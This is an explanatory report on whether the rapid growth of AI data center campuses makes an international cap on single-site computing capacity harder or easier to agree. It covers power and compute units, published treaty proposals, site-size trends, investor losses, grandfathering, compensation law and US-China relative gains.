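# Does the growth of AI campuses make an international cap on facility size harder or easier to agree?

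## What a facility cap is and how large AI sites have become

Companies train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models on specialized chips, which they install by the hundred thousand in data centers. The largest installations are AI campuses, which are groups of data center buildings on one site, built mainly for AI. In November 2026 the three biggest each had roughly 0.8 to 1 gigawatt (GW) of electrical capacity for their computing hardware, and the biggest under construction should reach more than twice that in 2028. A 1 GW site uses as much electricity as about a million American homes, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* by Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of such sites from satellite images, permits and company disclosures.

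A facility cap is an agreed limit on the computing capacity or electrical power of a single AI site. More computing capacity in one place makes it easier to train more capable models. People who expect such models to become dangerous, either through misuse or because nobody can control them, therefore see limiting the hardware as a way to slow development. An international cap would bind the states that signed it, and each would enforce it on its own companies.

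Whether the growth of AI campuses makes such a cap harder or easier to agree depends a good deal on whether the cap only stops further growth or reverses it. States would have to give up much less under the first kind. Whether states would sign a cap is also a separate question from whether that cap would still achieve anything, though people often confuse the two.

### Units

A site's power, measured in megawatts (MW), can mean either IT power, the electrical capacity available to the computing hardware alone, or facility power, which also includes cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates peak facility power by multiplying IT power by about 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for other owners, unless there is better evidence for a particular site. A treaty that set a limit of "1,000 MW" without specifying IT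 or facility power would leave 200 to 400 MW in dispute at every site near the limit.

An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing capacity equal to one Nvidia H100 chip. Sites contain different chips, so Epoch AI adds up the peak speed of all the chips on a site and divides by the peak speed of an H100, about 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second at 8-bit precision (a coarse number format that is precise enough for AI work).

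The operations in question are floating-point operations, or FLOP: single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. A count in FLOP measures the total work that went into training a model. A figure in FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures how fast hardware can do that work. The two are linked in the obvious way:

training computation (FLOP) = H100-equivalents × 1.98 × 10^15 × share of peak speed achieved × seconds

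A facility cap limits the first term on the right, and so limits speed. It does not limit the total, because the owner of a smaller site can run it for longer.

The choice between megawatts and H100-equivalents matters because newer chips do more work per watt. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for a single site's IT power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024 (about 2.3 times a year), while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months (about 3.3 times a year). The ratio suggests, very roughly, that under a cap fixed in megawatts, a site at the limit could increase its computing capacity by some 40 percent a year as its owner replaced old chips. A cap in H100-equivalents would not loosen in this way, but inspectors would have to know which chips were inside.

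### What people have proposed

Most published proposals for limiting AI hardware or training are neighbors of the facility cap, and it is easy to mistake them for it.

The best known kind of cap limits the computation used to train one model. In 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty around such a limit, which they called a global compute cap. It would prohibit states from developing, possessing or using any AI system above a "Moratorium Threshold", initially 10^24 FLOP, and require regulation and safeguards for systems above 10^21 FLOP. The parties would meet at least once a year to review the upper threshold. Under the draft, states would report the amount and location of large concentrations of advanced chips, and accept verification that nobody is using them to cross the threshold. The draft sets no limit on the size of these concentrations, so a company could own a site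 of any size and still comply.

Another kind of cap limits the chips a whole country may have. The United States tried this in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule that has since been rescinded. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, describes a middle tier of countries that faced strict caps on their access to advanced chips, with more chips available to companies that cut supply chain ties with China and met compliance standards. A national total does not limit how many of those chips can sit on one campus. The United States also imposed these caps on other countries, which is politically different from the strongest parties accepting a limit on themselves.

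In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, published a stricter scheme. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The ban would prohibit training models that were already ordinary in 2025, such as the Chinese open model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

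The same draft prohibits any concentration of more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips at 2025 prices, outside a monitored facility. By the formula above, 16 H100s running at half their peak speed would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24. Someone with a cluster at the limit could therefore do little training in secret, which helps explain why the limit is so low. A site with a million H100-equivalents would pass 10^24 FLOP in under 20 minutes, so the scheme has to govern how large sites are used.

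*Article V Chip Consolidation*, a companion treaty text on the website If Anyone Builds It, would let existing chips remain and would not make large data centers shrink. These could stay where they are, under private ownership, as long as their government and an international agency can confirm that they do only permitted work, such as running old models. Owners of small groups of chips may have to move them into larger sites. This rule conflicts with the aim of a facility cap, because monitoring is simpler when the chips are in a few big sites, while a cap would push owners to spread them over many more. A treaty could contain both, but its drafters would have to decide which they wanted more.

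Two other plans come closer to limiting the speed of hardware. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre proposes a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP on the total computation behind any AI model's output and a second ceiling of 10^20 FLOP/s on the rate at which a model may run. The second ceiling applies to each AI system, not to the cluster or site it runs on. About 50,000 H100s at peak speed provide 10^20 FLOP/s, so a campus with a million H100s could run twenty such systems at once without breaking the rules. Aguirre also describes chips that connect only to other chips on an approved list, which he notes could cap the size of a communicating cluster. A facility cap might work this way, but he presents the method as one of several technical tools and names no maximum size.

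*A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, sets out three phases: national measures to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, international institutions to keep those measures stable, and then research on AI that humans can control. Its published summary gives no limit on a cluster's computing rate or a site's size. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, also written for ControlAI, Leahy and Alfour oppose a US-only ban on new data centers, which they call unilateral disarmament. The penalties they propose for an international agreement include export controls on countries that build data centers "above a certain level". This resembles a facility cap, but they don't specify the level, and the phrase could equally refer to a country's total or to a single site.

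No government has proposed an international cap on the size of AI sites. The closest equivalent is a proposed domestic limit of 200 MW per site in Israel, which Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA, Four Partners Plan 200,000+ GPUs in Israel by 2030* (2026) reports among the country's electricity grid constraints. Scher and colleagues say that the political will does not yet exist even for their own, more developed scheme. Without a government proposal to assess, the evidence on a facility cap's prospects has to come from the interests of the likely parties and from comparable cases.

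### How large the sites are

In August 2024 the largest AI site in the world, a Google data center in Papillion, Nebraska, had the capacity of about 80,000 H100s. Colossus 1, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX, passed it in September with 100,000 and had doubled in capacity by February 2025. An Amazon campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, built for the AI company Anthropic, reached 300,000 in June 2025 and 690,000 in March 2026. Meta's Prometheus was the largest site in May 2026, with 760,000, and SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee was projected to have 1.1 million from July.

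Epoch AI fitted a trend to the ten record-holders up to May 2026 and found that the record had grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since August 2024, doubling about every seven months. This rate is uncertain because it rests on only ten points, each an estimate. When the researchers randomly varied the data within its likely errors a thousand times, most of the fitted rates fell between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year, so the doubling time could plausibly be anywhere from five to ten months. Growth is also uneven. As of June 2026, Epoch AI expected no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, after which two campuses of around 3.5 million H100-equivalents would bring the record back to the trend.

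Measured by IT power, the ranking in November 2026 was as follows.

| Site | IT power, November 2026 | Planned IT power | Planned completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW | 2028 |
| Colossus 2 | 946 MW | 1,531 MW | 2027 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | outside the top five | |
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | outside the top three | 2,263 MW | 2028 |
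| OpenAI Stargate New Mexico | outside the top three | 1,750 MW | 2028 |
| Meta Hyperion | outside the top three | 1,632 MW | 2028 |

These are estimates by Epoch AI, which expects about 80 percent of its IT power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. New Carlisle's true figure could easily be 800 MW or 1,300 MW, and the order of the top three is uncertain.

The ranking also depends on the unit, since New Carlisle has the most power but Colossus 2 has the most computing capacity. Stargate New Mexico ranks third among the planned sites by power, but Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that it will have 5.1 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028. That is more than four times the capacity Colossus 2 was due to have in July 2026, with less than twice the power.

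The planned figures cover only sites where construction has started and completion looks reasonably likely. SpaceX has asked for up to 6 GW for a campus in Cochise County, Arizona, to be called Colossus 3, as Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026) reports. The county had not yet voted on it at the end of November. A campus half that size would still be larger than every site in the table.

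This section has so far treated each campus as a single facility, but a treaty might not be able to, because operators can link several campuses and train one model across them. This was uncommon at the time of the June analysis, and nobody had shown it at the largest scale. However, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* projected that a linked network could use 2 to 45 GW by 2030, compared with 1 to 5 GW for a single campus. A cap on each fenced site would encourage owners to spread their computing across several sites, while a cap on everything connected by fast cable might count sites across half a country as one facility.

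### Freeze and rollback

A freeze is a cap set at or above the size of the largest existing site, so it stops growth without removing existing capacity. If states agreed today on a cap of 1,100 MW of IT power, every operating site would comply, based on the estimates in the table. New Carlisle would have to stop about 825 MW short of its planned size, and Fairwater Wisconsin would end up at less than half of its planned size. The owners would lose that expansion, and perhaps money already spent on it.

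A rollback is a cap set below the size of existing sites, so that owners must shut, split or move some of their capacity. Under a 500 MW cap, the three largest sites alone would together exceed the limit by about 1,300 MW. The speaker in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk published by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, compares decommissioning a data center to decommissioning nuclear weapons under the START treaties between Washington and Moscow. The comparison fits a rollback but not a freeze. Negotiators can soften a rollback by exempting sites already built or approved (grandfathering), but a 500 MW cap that exempts every existing site above 500 MW only stops newcomers from catching up.

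As AI sites grow, a fixed cap can change from a freeze into a rollback. In September 2024, a limit of 100,000 H100-equivalents would have been a freeze, because it matched the size of the largest site in the world. Today the same limit would be a severe rollback, requiring Colossus 2 to give up nine-tenths of its capacity. Each doubling therefore makes an agreement harder to sign if its limit is a fixed number above which sites are thought to be dangerous. Growth need not make it harder to agree to freeze sites at whatever size they have reached, at least on this account, because a freeze would remove no operating capacity in 2026, just as in 2024.

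The larger AI sites are when that freeze is signed, the less effective it will be. *Keep the Future Human* would allow a training run of at most 10^27 FLOP for any model. At half of peak speed, a site frozen at 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about four months for such a run. A site frozen at the size of Colossus 2 would need eleven days and could complete about thirty such runs a year. Better methods would weaken the cap further, even if every party kept to it. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, two years after signing, a site of unchanged size could do what would have taken nine times the hardware at signing.

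## How money already invested raises resistance to a cap

The money already spent on the largest AI campuses, tens of billions of dollars each, is a sunk cost. It is gone whether or not states agree on a cap, so it shouldn't affect what a rational owner does next. This weakens the most obvious argument that growth makes a cap harder to agree, which is that companies would fight to keep what they paid for.

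A better version of the argument is based on future earnings. Before construction, an owner compares what a site will earn with the whole cost of building and running it. Once the site is finished, the construction money has been spent, and the site is worth keeping as long as it earns more than it costs to run. A rollback would take those earnings away, so the owner has more to lose than when the site was only a plan, even if the owner now regrets building it.

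### What a finished site earns

AI campuses currently earn far more than they cost to run. In *The Compute Coalition*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) use a model to estimate that a 100 MW site filled with Nvidia's Blackwell chips would bring in nearly $200 million a month when it first runs at full capacity. They also think most costs scale with size, so a 1 GW site might bring in about $24 billion in its first full year. An owner that uses the chips itself saves roughly that much in rent.

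Epoch AI puts the full annual cost of a site with 1 GW of IT power at $8.5 billion, with the price of the chips and buildings spread over their useful lives. Little of that is the cost of running the site. Electricity costs about $0.6 billion a year, based on Epoch AI's inputs for electricity price, cooling and average use. The brokerage Bernstein also found that operating costs, the largest of which is power, are modest compared with the initial outlay, according to Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*.

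On these figures, a new site is so profitable that its owner would resist a cap even before construction started, so the distinction between sunk and future costs hardly matters. It matters more as the chips age. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that monthly revenue per 100 MW could fall into the tens of millions of dollars before the owner replaces the chips. At $50 million a month per 100 MW, a 1 GW site would earn $6 billion a year, which is less than the full cost of $8.5 billion but ten times the power bill. Nobody would build a site for those earnings, but an owner who already had one would keep it running and object to shutting it.

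The revenue estimate is much less certain than the cost estimate, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues acknowledge. They assume an average starting price of $10 an hour for each GB200 unit and 70 percent utilization, and nobody knows how quickly rental prices will fall.

A facility cap would probably destroy less than these earnings, because an owner could move the excess chips to another site. Epoch AI puts the typical cost of a gigawatt of server power at $44 billion, of which $30 billion goes on computing hardware and $14 billion on buildings, power equipment, land and other items. The hardware can in principle move, but only to a site with electricity. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that an American site takes about 24 months to go from approval to running its first chips. Chips stored for two years would earn nothing while newer chips surpassed them.

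An owner's loss therefore depends a lot on how much notice it gets. With three years' notice, many owners could build smaller sites first and run the old chips until they were nearly worthless. They would lose most of what the excess hardware would have earned if they had only six months.

### How much money is at stake, and whose

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that, as of October, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company Alphabet expect to make $720 to $740 billion in capital investments in 2026. Amazon accounts for about $220 billion, Alphabet for $195 to $205 billion, Microsoft for about $170 billion and Meta for $135 to $145 billion. The four spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald thinks a trillion dollars in 2027 is likely.

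Not all of this goes into AI. Only $51 billion of Amazon's $79 billion in the third quarter went to its cloud business. However, capital spending leaves out money that the companies have promised but not yet paid. Stanciuc (2026), in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*, reports that Bloomberg counted more than $3 trillion of future commitments at these four companies and Oracle. About $1.3 trillion of that is for leases that have yet to start, some of which run for 30 years. The total also includes short-term orders, and some of it is unrelated to data centers.

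Only a small part of this money is in sites that a facility cap would affect. A 500 MW cap would remove about 1,300 MW from the three largest operating sites. At Epoch AI's typical price, that capacity cost about $57 billion, less than the four companies spent in an average month of the third quarter. Bernstein's estimate of about $35 billion per gigawatt would not change this conclusion, nor would the $50 to $60 billion given by Nvidia, which sells most of the chips. The loss would still be large for the handful of owners who would bear it.

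*The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), by the economist Mancur Olson, explains why that matters. Olson argued that large groups are bad at pursuing a shared interest because each member gains only a little from success, and gains it whether or not they helped, so most leave the work to others. In a small group, one member's share of the benefit can be large enough to justify acting alone. A company that stands to lose $10 billion can sensibly spend $100 million on lobbying if this lowers the chance of a cap by more than one percentage point. If a cap reduced the risk of an AI disaster, billions of people would benefit, but hardly any of them would find it worthwhile to campaign for it for even a day.

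Outside lenders and shareholders now share the companies' interest in avoiding a cap. Until recently, the largest companies could pay for data centers out of their own earnings. In the third quarter, Alphabet's capital spending was 121 percent of the cash its operations brought in, and the company sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Amazon and Meta also spent more than their operations brought in. A company that has borrowed against future earnings would find a cap harder to absorb financially than one that paid in cash.

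Meta could lose money if a cap made Hyperion, the campus it is building in Louisiana, less useful, even though other investors own most of the buildings. *9家科技巨头背后还有3万亿美元“隐藏账单”* (2026), published by the Chinese financial site 金融界, relays a Wall Street Journal analysis of the project's finances. Funds managed by Blue Owl Capital own most of the project, which raised about $27 billion by selling bonds. Meta owns a minority share and will rent the site from 2029, for four years at first, with options to extend to 20. If it leaves before the 20 years are up, it has to compensate the bondholders for any losses. Whether Meta would owe anything if a government ordered the site to shrink presumably depends on the wording of its guarantee to the bondholders.

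Olson's argument implies that the industry would probably resist a cap, but not that it would win. Governments have passed many environmental and safety laws that imposed large costs on a few companies to benefit everyone else. The political scientist James Q. Wilson thought that passing such laws usually took a skilled campaigner and often a scandal. A facility cap would also divide the industry more than most regulation does, because many companies own AI data centers far smaller than any likely limit, and some of them would be happy to see the biggest campuses shrink.

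### How the loss changes as a site ages

An owner has less to lose from a cap as a site ages. Suppose, for simplicity, that a site with 1 GW of facility power cost $29 billion, which Epoch AI (2025) gives as typical, and that the owner writes it off evenly over five years, or $5.8 billion a year. If a cap halves the site after one year, the owner loses half of the remaining $23.2 billion, or $11.6 billion. If the cap comes after four years, only $5.8 billion remains and the loss is $2.9 billion.

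The five-year figure is too simple, because buildings last much longer than chips. Alphabet said on its October earnings call, quoted by Fitzgerald, that its servers and networking equipment generally have useful lives of six years and its data centers seven to 40. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that owners replace chips every four years. The table shows the same $29 billion site with computing hardware written off over either six or four years and everything else over 20. Epoch AI's split gives about $19.8 billion for computing hardware and about $9.2 billion for everything else.

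| Write-off period | Loss if halved after one year | Loss if halved after four years |
|---|---|---|
| Five years for everything | $11.6 billion | $2.9 billion |
| Six years for hardware, 20 for the rest | $12.6 billion | $7.0 billion |
| Four years for hardware, 20 for the rest | $11.8 billion | $3.7 billion |

The loss in the first year is similar in every row. The loss after four years more than doubles if the chips last six years, because the chips still have a third of their value then and the buildings have most of theirs. The 20-year assumption matters less. With six-year chips, replacing it with either end of Alphabet's range gives a loss after four years of $5.3 or $7.4 billion.

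The lifetime of the chips is the biggest unknown. In Epoch AI's model, a site with 1 GW of IT power costs about $13 billion a year if the hardware lasts three years and $7 billion a year if it lasts seven.

Book value also only approximates what the owner would lose. Half of a new 1 GW site might earn $12 billion in its first year, by the estimates above, so book value probably understates the loss from a sudden rollback at a young site. It may overstate the loss at an old site whose chips nobody wants to rent. A crash in the price of computing would shrink the actual loss much faster than aging does.

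All three versions imply that resistance at a particular site should fade as its chips age. The owner has least to lose just before replacing them, when the old chips are nearly worthless and it has not yet paid for new ones. Resistance should rise again once it buys the new chips.

The book value exposed to a cap falls as a single site ages, but not across an industry that keeps building. Suppose an owner builds one of these $29 billion sites every year and writes each one off evenly over five years. One year after finishing the first, it has $23.2 billion of book value exposed. Four years later it has five sites with a combined book value of $58 billion, although the oldest has been fully written off. Halving them all would cost $29 billion. Exposure stays at that level for as long as the owner keeps building at the same pace.

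Investment has accelerated. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four largest spenders invested about $250 billion in 2024, roughly a third of what they expect to invest in 2026. When spending grows this quickly, most of the book value at any time is in new equipment. If states delayed a rollback in the hope that owners would mind less once their chips were old, the total at stake would probably rise, unless construction slowed.

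### Why a freeze meets less resistance

A freeze leaves operating sites alone, so it avoids most of the losses described so far, but it threatens sites under construction. Under a cap of 1,100 MW of IT power, Microsoft would have to cut about 1,160 MW from the planned size of its Fairwater Wisconsin campus. The sunk cost would be fairly small for now because, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, the chips usually arrive at the end of construction. Even if Microsoft had finished every building, the part above the limit would have cost about $16 billion at Epoch AI's typical price for everything except the hardware. Microsoft could send the chips to other sites.

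An owner's expected profits from growth are much larger than this, and the forward-looking version of the argument has to count them too. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a planned 100 MW site in the United States is worth about $10 billion over its life, after costs. Banning the extra 1,160 MW everywhere would therefore be extremely expensive for Microsoft, but a freeze on facility size would only require it to split that capacity between two or more places. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say savings from scale are typically small relative to total spending.

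The main financial cost of splitting a campus would be delay. A year's delay would cost an estimated $550 million or so per 100 MW, or $6.4 billion for the capacity Fairwater would lose. That is enough to give a company reason to lobby against a cap, but it is a small fraction of what the capacity is worth. A company that wants to train a single enormous model might also lose an advantage over its competitors, and the value of that is harder to estimate.

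The biggest owners might want a freeze if it stopped rivals from catching up, but that depends on how states write it. The leader would have reason to dislike a uniform ceiling of 1,100 MW, because smaller competitors could still build up to that size while the leader could not pull further ahead. A rule that held each site to its present size and allowed no new ones above, say, 500 MW would suit the leader much better, since nobody could match what it already had.

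The leader also keeps changing, and the two largest sites today, New Carlisle and Colossus 2, are due to grow by more than half. A company might welcome a freeze if it had just finished a record-breaking site and had nothing bigger planned, but none of the leading companies appears to be in that position.

Companies' statements to investors point the same way. Fitzgerald reports that Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027 and that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the present a "once in a lifetime opportunity". Stanciuc reports that Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, expects to "continue investing aggressively". Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said that demand still exceeds supply, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). Companies that can't build fast enough to serve their customers would be unlikely to support a limit on growth,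 though none of these remarks was about a cap, and executives have reason to sound confident on earnings calls.

There is little direct evidence of lobbying, probably because no government has proposed an international facility cap. The closest evidence is probably a May 2023 statement by three leaders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They suggested that an international agreement could limit how fast the most advanced AI improves each year, while leaving less capable systems largely alone. Critics at the time suspected that OpenAI was calling for regulation to hold back competitors. In January 2025 the company announced Stargate, a plan for $500 billion of data centers over four years, so it now has much more to lose from a limit than it did in 2023. If sunk investment raises resistance, OpenAI should have become less enthusiastic about limits since then, but one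 company's history is weak evidence either way.

### What grandfathering buys

States can reduce resistance to a lower cap by exempting existing sites, much as US zoning law gives vested rights to builders who have already started. Current owners would then avoid the losses that would give them the strongest reason to oppose the cap. Some may even support it, because a large exempt site becomes more valuable when nobody else can build one.

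A cap that exempts existing campuses shrinks none of them, and it is harder for those who started building later to accept. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together appear to have less computing power than the New Carlisle campus in the United States. If a 500 MW cap exempted New Carlisle, European governments would be promising never to build a campus of the size the United States could keep.

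An exemption for existing facilities can also last much longer than lawmakers intend. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 set pollution standards for new power plants and largely exempted existing ones. Owners kept old coal plants running for decades, partly because replacements would have had to meet the standards. An exempt AI campus might last even longer, because its owner could keep the building and install better chips every few years.

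An exemption for existing sites would also have to define which sites count as existing. Treaty negotiations take time, and companies would see the exemption coming. They would hurry to finish sites they had started if it covered only operating ones, or collect approvals if it covered every approved site. Companies already file speculative requests for electricity connections, and industry insiders told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that two-thirds of data center power requests are dropped when developers have to pay something. An exemption for approved sites could therefore protect a great deal of capacity that nobody was seriously planning to build. A cutoff date before the start of negotiations would avoid both problems, but it would anger companies that had spent money since then.

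A better compromise may be to exempt existing chips but not the site. An owner could run its current chips until they wore out, but any replacements would have to fit under the cap. On the estimates above, this exemption would expire after about four to six years, when the owner had written off the chips and had only part of the value of its buildings left to lose. Until then, the cap would not affect existing sites. Inspectors would have to track the chips on each site, and owners would be tempted to keep old ones running for as long as possible.

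### Whether states would owe compensation

Governments could also pay owners for their losses, and in some cases they might have to. There are more than 2,000 investment treaties, and they usually let a foreign investor take the host government to international arbitration. Most require compensation if the government expropriates an investment. This can include indirect expropriation, where the investor keeps the property but new rules destroy most of its value.

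A cap that applied equally to everyone would have a reasonable defense against expropriation claims. In *Methanex v. United States* (2005), a Canadian company challenged California's ban on a gasoline additive. The arbitrators held that a non-discriminatory rule made for a public purpose and with due process is not normally expropriation, unless the government had specifically committed to the investor that it would not regulate. Governments competing for AI campuses may well have made such commitments. Exempting existing sites could also weaken the defense if the exempt sites belonged to domestic companies and the others to foreign ones.

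A state can also end up paying without losing in arbitration. After Germany decided in 2011 to close its nuclear plants, the Swedish state-owned utility Vattenfall brought a treaty claim over its reactors. In 2021, Germany agreed to pay four utilities about €2.4 billion in total, and Vattenfall dropped the case. Some of the pressure to settle came from Germany's own constitutional court rather than the treaty claim.

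For the largest sites of 2026, investment treaty claims would matter less than domestic law. Most of these sites are in the United States and belong to American companies, which can't bring treaty claims against their own government. They would have to argue in US courts that a rollback took their property without the compensation the Constitution requires. The United States and China also have no bilateral investment treaty. Treaty claims are more likely in other countries where foreign companies have built large campuses.

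States that sign a cap could agree that their investors may not claim compensation from other signatories. Investors from non-signatory states would keep their rights, so a host government might have to compensate them while paying nothing to investors from signatory states. The amount would depend heavily on how arbitrators valued the loss. Half of a new 1 GW site costs about $14.5 billion to build, but scaling up Phillips-Robins and colleagues' estimate of lifetime value gives around $50 billion for the same half.

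## How governments' support for their own AI companies affects a deal

A government that wants a treaty can overrule the companies that would lose money under it. It is less likely to overrule national champions, which are companies it supports because it treats their success as a national interest. It counts their losses as the country's losses, and its negotiators argue the industry's case.

Rivalry between states would be an obstacle to a deal even if no company lobbied. A government may care more about its computing capacity relative to a rival's than about the total amount it has. It could then refuse a cap that would make everyone safer, including itself.

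### How campuses become national assets

AI campuses become national assets largely because officials expect computing capacity to decide which country leads in AI. Feith (2026) testified to the US Senate's banking committee that talent, capital, energy and data all matter to the competition with China, but that computing power is likely to be decisive. If that is right, capping the size of the largest American campus would limit American power, regardless of the effect on the owner's profits.

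AI companies make the same argument. Anthropic, the company for which Amazon built the New Carlisle campus, argues that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Anthropic may well believe this, but it also has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

Governments get more involved as sites grow, because a gigawatt campus needs permits, grid connections and often tax breaks. Officials who have provided these have reason to defend the campus. President Trump said in September 2026 that communities should oppose data centers only if they want to "end up being backwards and poor", according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Two weeks earlier he had alleged a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers, according to ABC News' *Trump insists he's not downplaying AI risk* (2026).

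A government can value the campuses without liking the company that uses them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a bogeyman to Trump's supporters. The administration has nevertheless kept supporting data centers, including those that Anthropic depends on.

### Relative gains

Political scientists say that a state cares about relative gains when it minds a partner gaining more from an agreement than it does. Joseph Grieco expressed this in 1988 with a simple formula:

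U = V − k(W − V)

V is what the state gains, W is what its partner gains, and k is how much the state minds the difference. The state signs if U is positive. When the partner gains more, the state signs only if k is below V/(W − V).

Suppose a rollback would reduce the danger from AI by an amount worth 10 each to the United States and China, and would cost the United States 6 and China nothing. The net gains would be 4 and 10, so the United States would refuse if k were above about 0.7, even though the deal would leave it better off. If the reduction in danger were worth 40 to each, the net gains would be 34 and 40, and the United States would sign unless k were above about 5.7. If the reduction were worth only 5 to each, the United States would lose from the deal whatever k was.

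A government that expects uncontrolled AI to be a disaster for everyone has little reason to care who is slightly ahead when it happens, so how governments see the danger matters a great deal.

Robert Powell objected in 1991 that states mind a gap only when the other side could later use it against them, for example in a war. Many American policymakers think AI is such a case. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticizes the view that the first country to build something like human-level AI wins because it will use that advantage strategically. If the advantage turned out to be small or brief, k should be small too, and a cap would be easier to agree.

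### The gap between the United States and China

Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. The gap between countries' largest individual sites is even wider.

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied the Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia, owned by Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. They used satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the buildings could use, and Huawei's chip sales to estimate what was inside. They put the operating chips at about 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. The world's largest site had about as much capacity as Horinger in August 2024, so Horinger is a little over two years behind.

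The estimate is imprecise, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, so Colossus 2 could be anywhere from 8 to 31 times as large as Horinger. Cottier and Bye also think two other Chinese sites probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. Even allowing for both uncertainties, Colossus 2 is far larger than China's largest site.

The gap between the largest American and Chinese sites will probably widen. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the Horinger site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. If the American campuses of around 3.5 million H100-equivalents are finished on schedule, each will have about 25 times as much computing power as Horinger by then.

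China's main shortage is chips. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce roughly 4 percent as much total computing capacity as Nvidia and is unlikely to catch up by 2030 because of US export controls. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's domestic supply of high-bandwidth memory (a component that AI chips need) in 2028, its output would be about 11 percent of Nvidia's, according to Epoch AI. China's advantage is electricity. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports that China's expansion of power generation could help it narrow the gap.

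Chinese companies also rent computing capacity abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts their access to foreign cloud services at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about twelve times Horinger's capacity. Counting only sites in China therefore understates the capacity Chinese companies can use, although Washington might be able to cut off some of what they rent.

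### What each side would give up

The table compares four possible limits, using sizes of 1.1 million H100-equivalents for Colossus 2 and 81,000 for Horinger. The last column assumes that China builds one site as large as the rules permit.

| Limit | Colossus 2 | Horinger | Ratio at signing | Lowest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback to 500,000 | Loses 600,000 | Can grow sixfold | 6 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
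| Freeze at 1.1 million | Loses planned growth | Can grow fourteenfold | 14 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| No growth at any site, and no large new sites | Loses planned growth | Loses planned growth | 14 to 1 | 14 to 1 |
| Every site halved | Loses 550,000 | Loses 40,000 | 14 to 1 | 14 to 1 |

A rollback takes the most capacity from the leading country. A limit of 500,000 H100-equivalents would take nothing from what China has now, or from what it is projected to have at Horinger by 2028. Halving Horinger would require a limit of about 40,000, which would cut Colossus 2's capacity by 96 percent. As American sites grow, a rollback to any fixed size becomes more unequal.

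A freeze at the leader's level would let China catch up while preventing the United States from building larger facilities. How much China would gain depends on whether it can get the chips. Huawei had sold 907,000 of its Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026, and Cottier and Bye count each as 0.76 of an H100. All of them on one site would equal about 690,000 H100s, well short of Colossus 2. If Horinger kept growing at its projected rate, it would need about six years to reach the limit.

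China could get there sooner by concentrating its chips. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek is planning a gigawatt-scale cluster of Huawei chips, according to Gerke's *Huawei Ascend 950DT*. Importing chips would be quicker still. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, warns that exporting three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 could let China build some of the world's largest AI data centers. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so three million would be enough for almost three sites the size of Colossus 2. A freeze is therefore much safer for Washington with export controls than without them. Beijing would prefer a freeze without them, and might ask for looser controls in return for signing.

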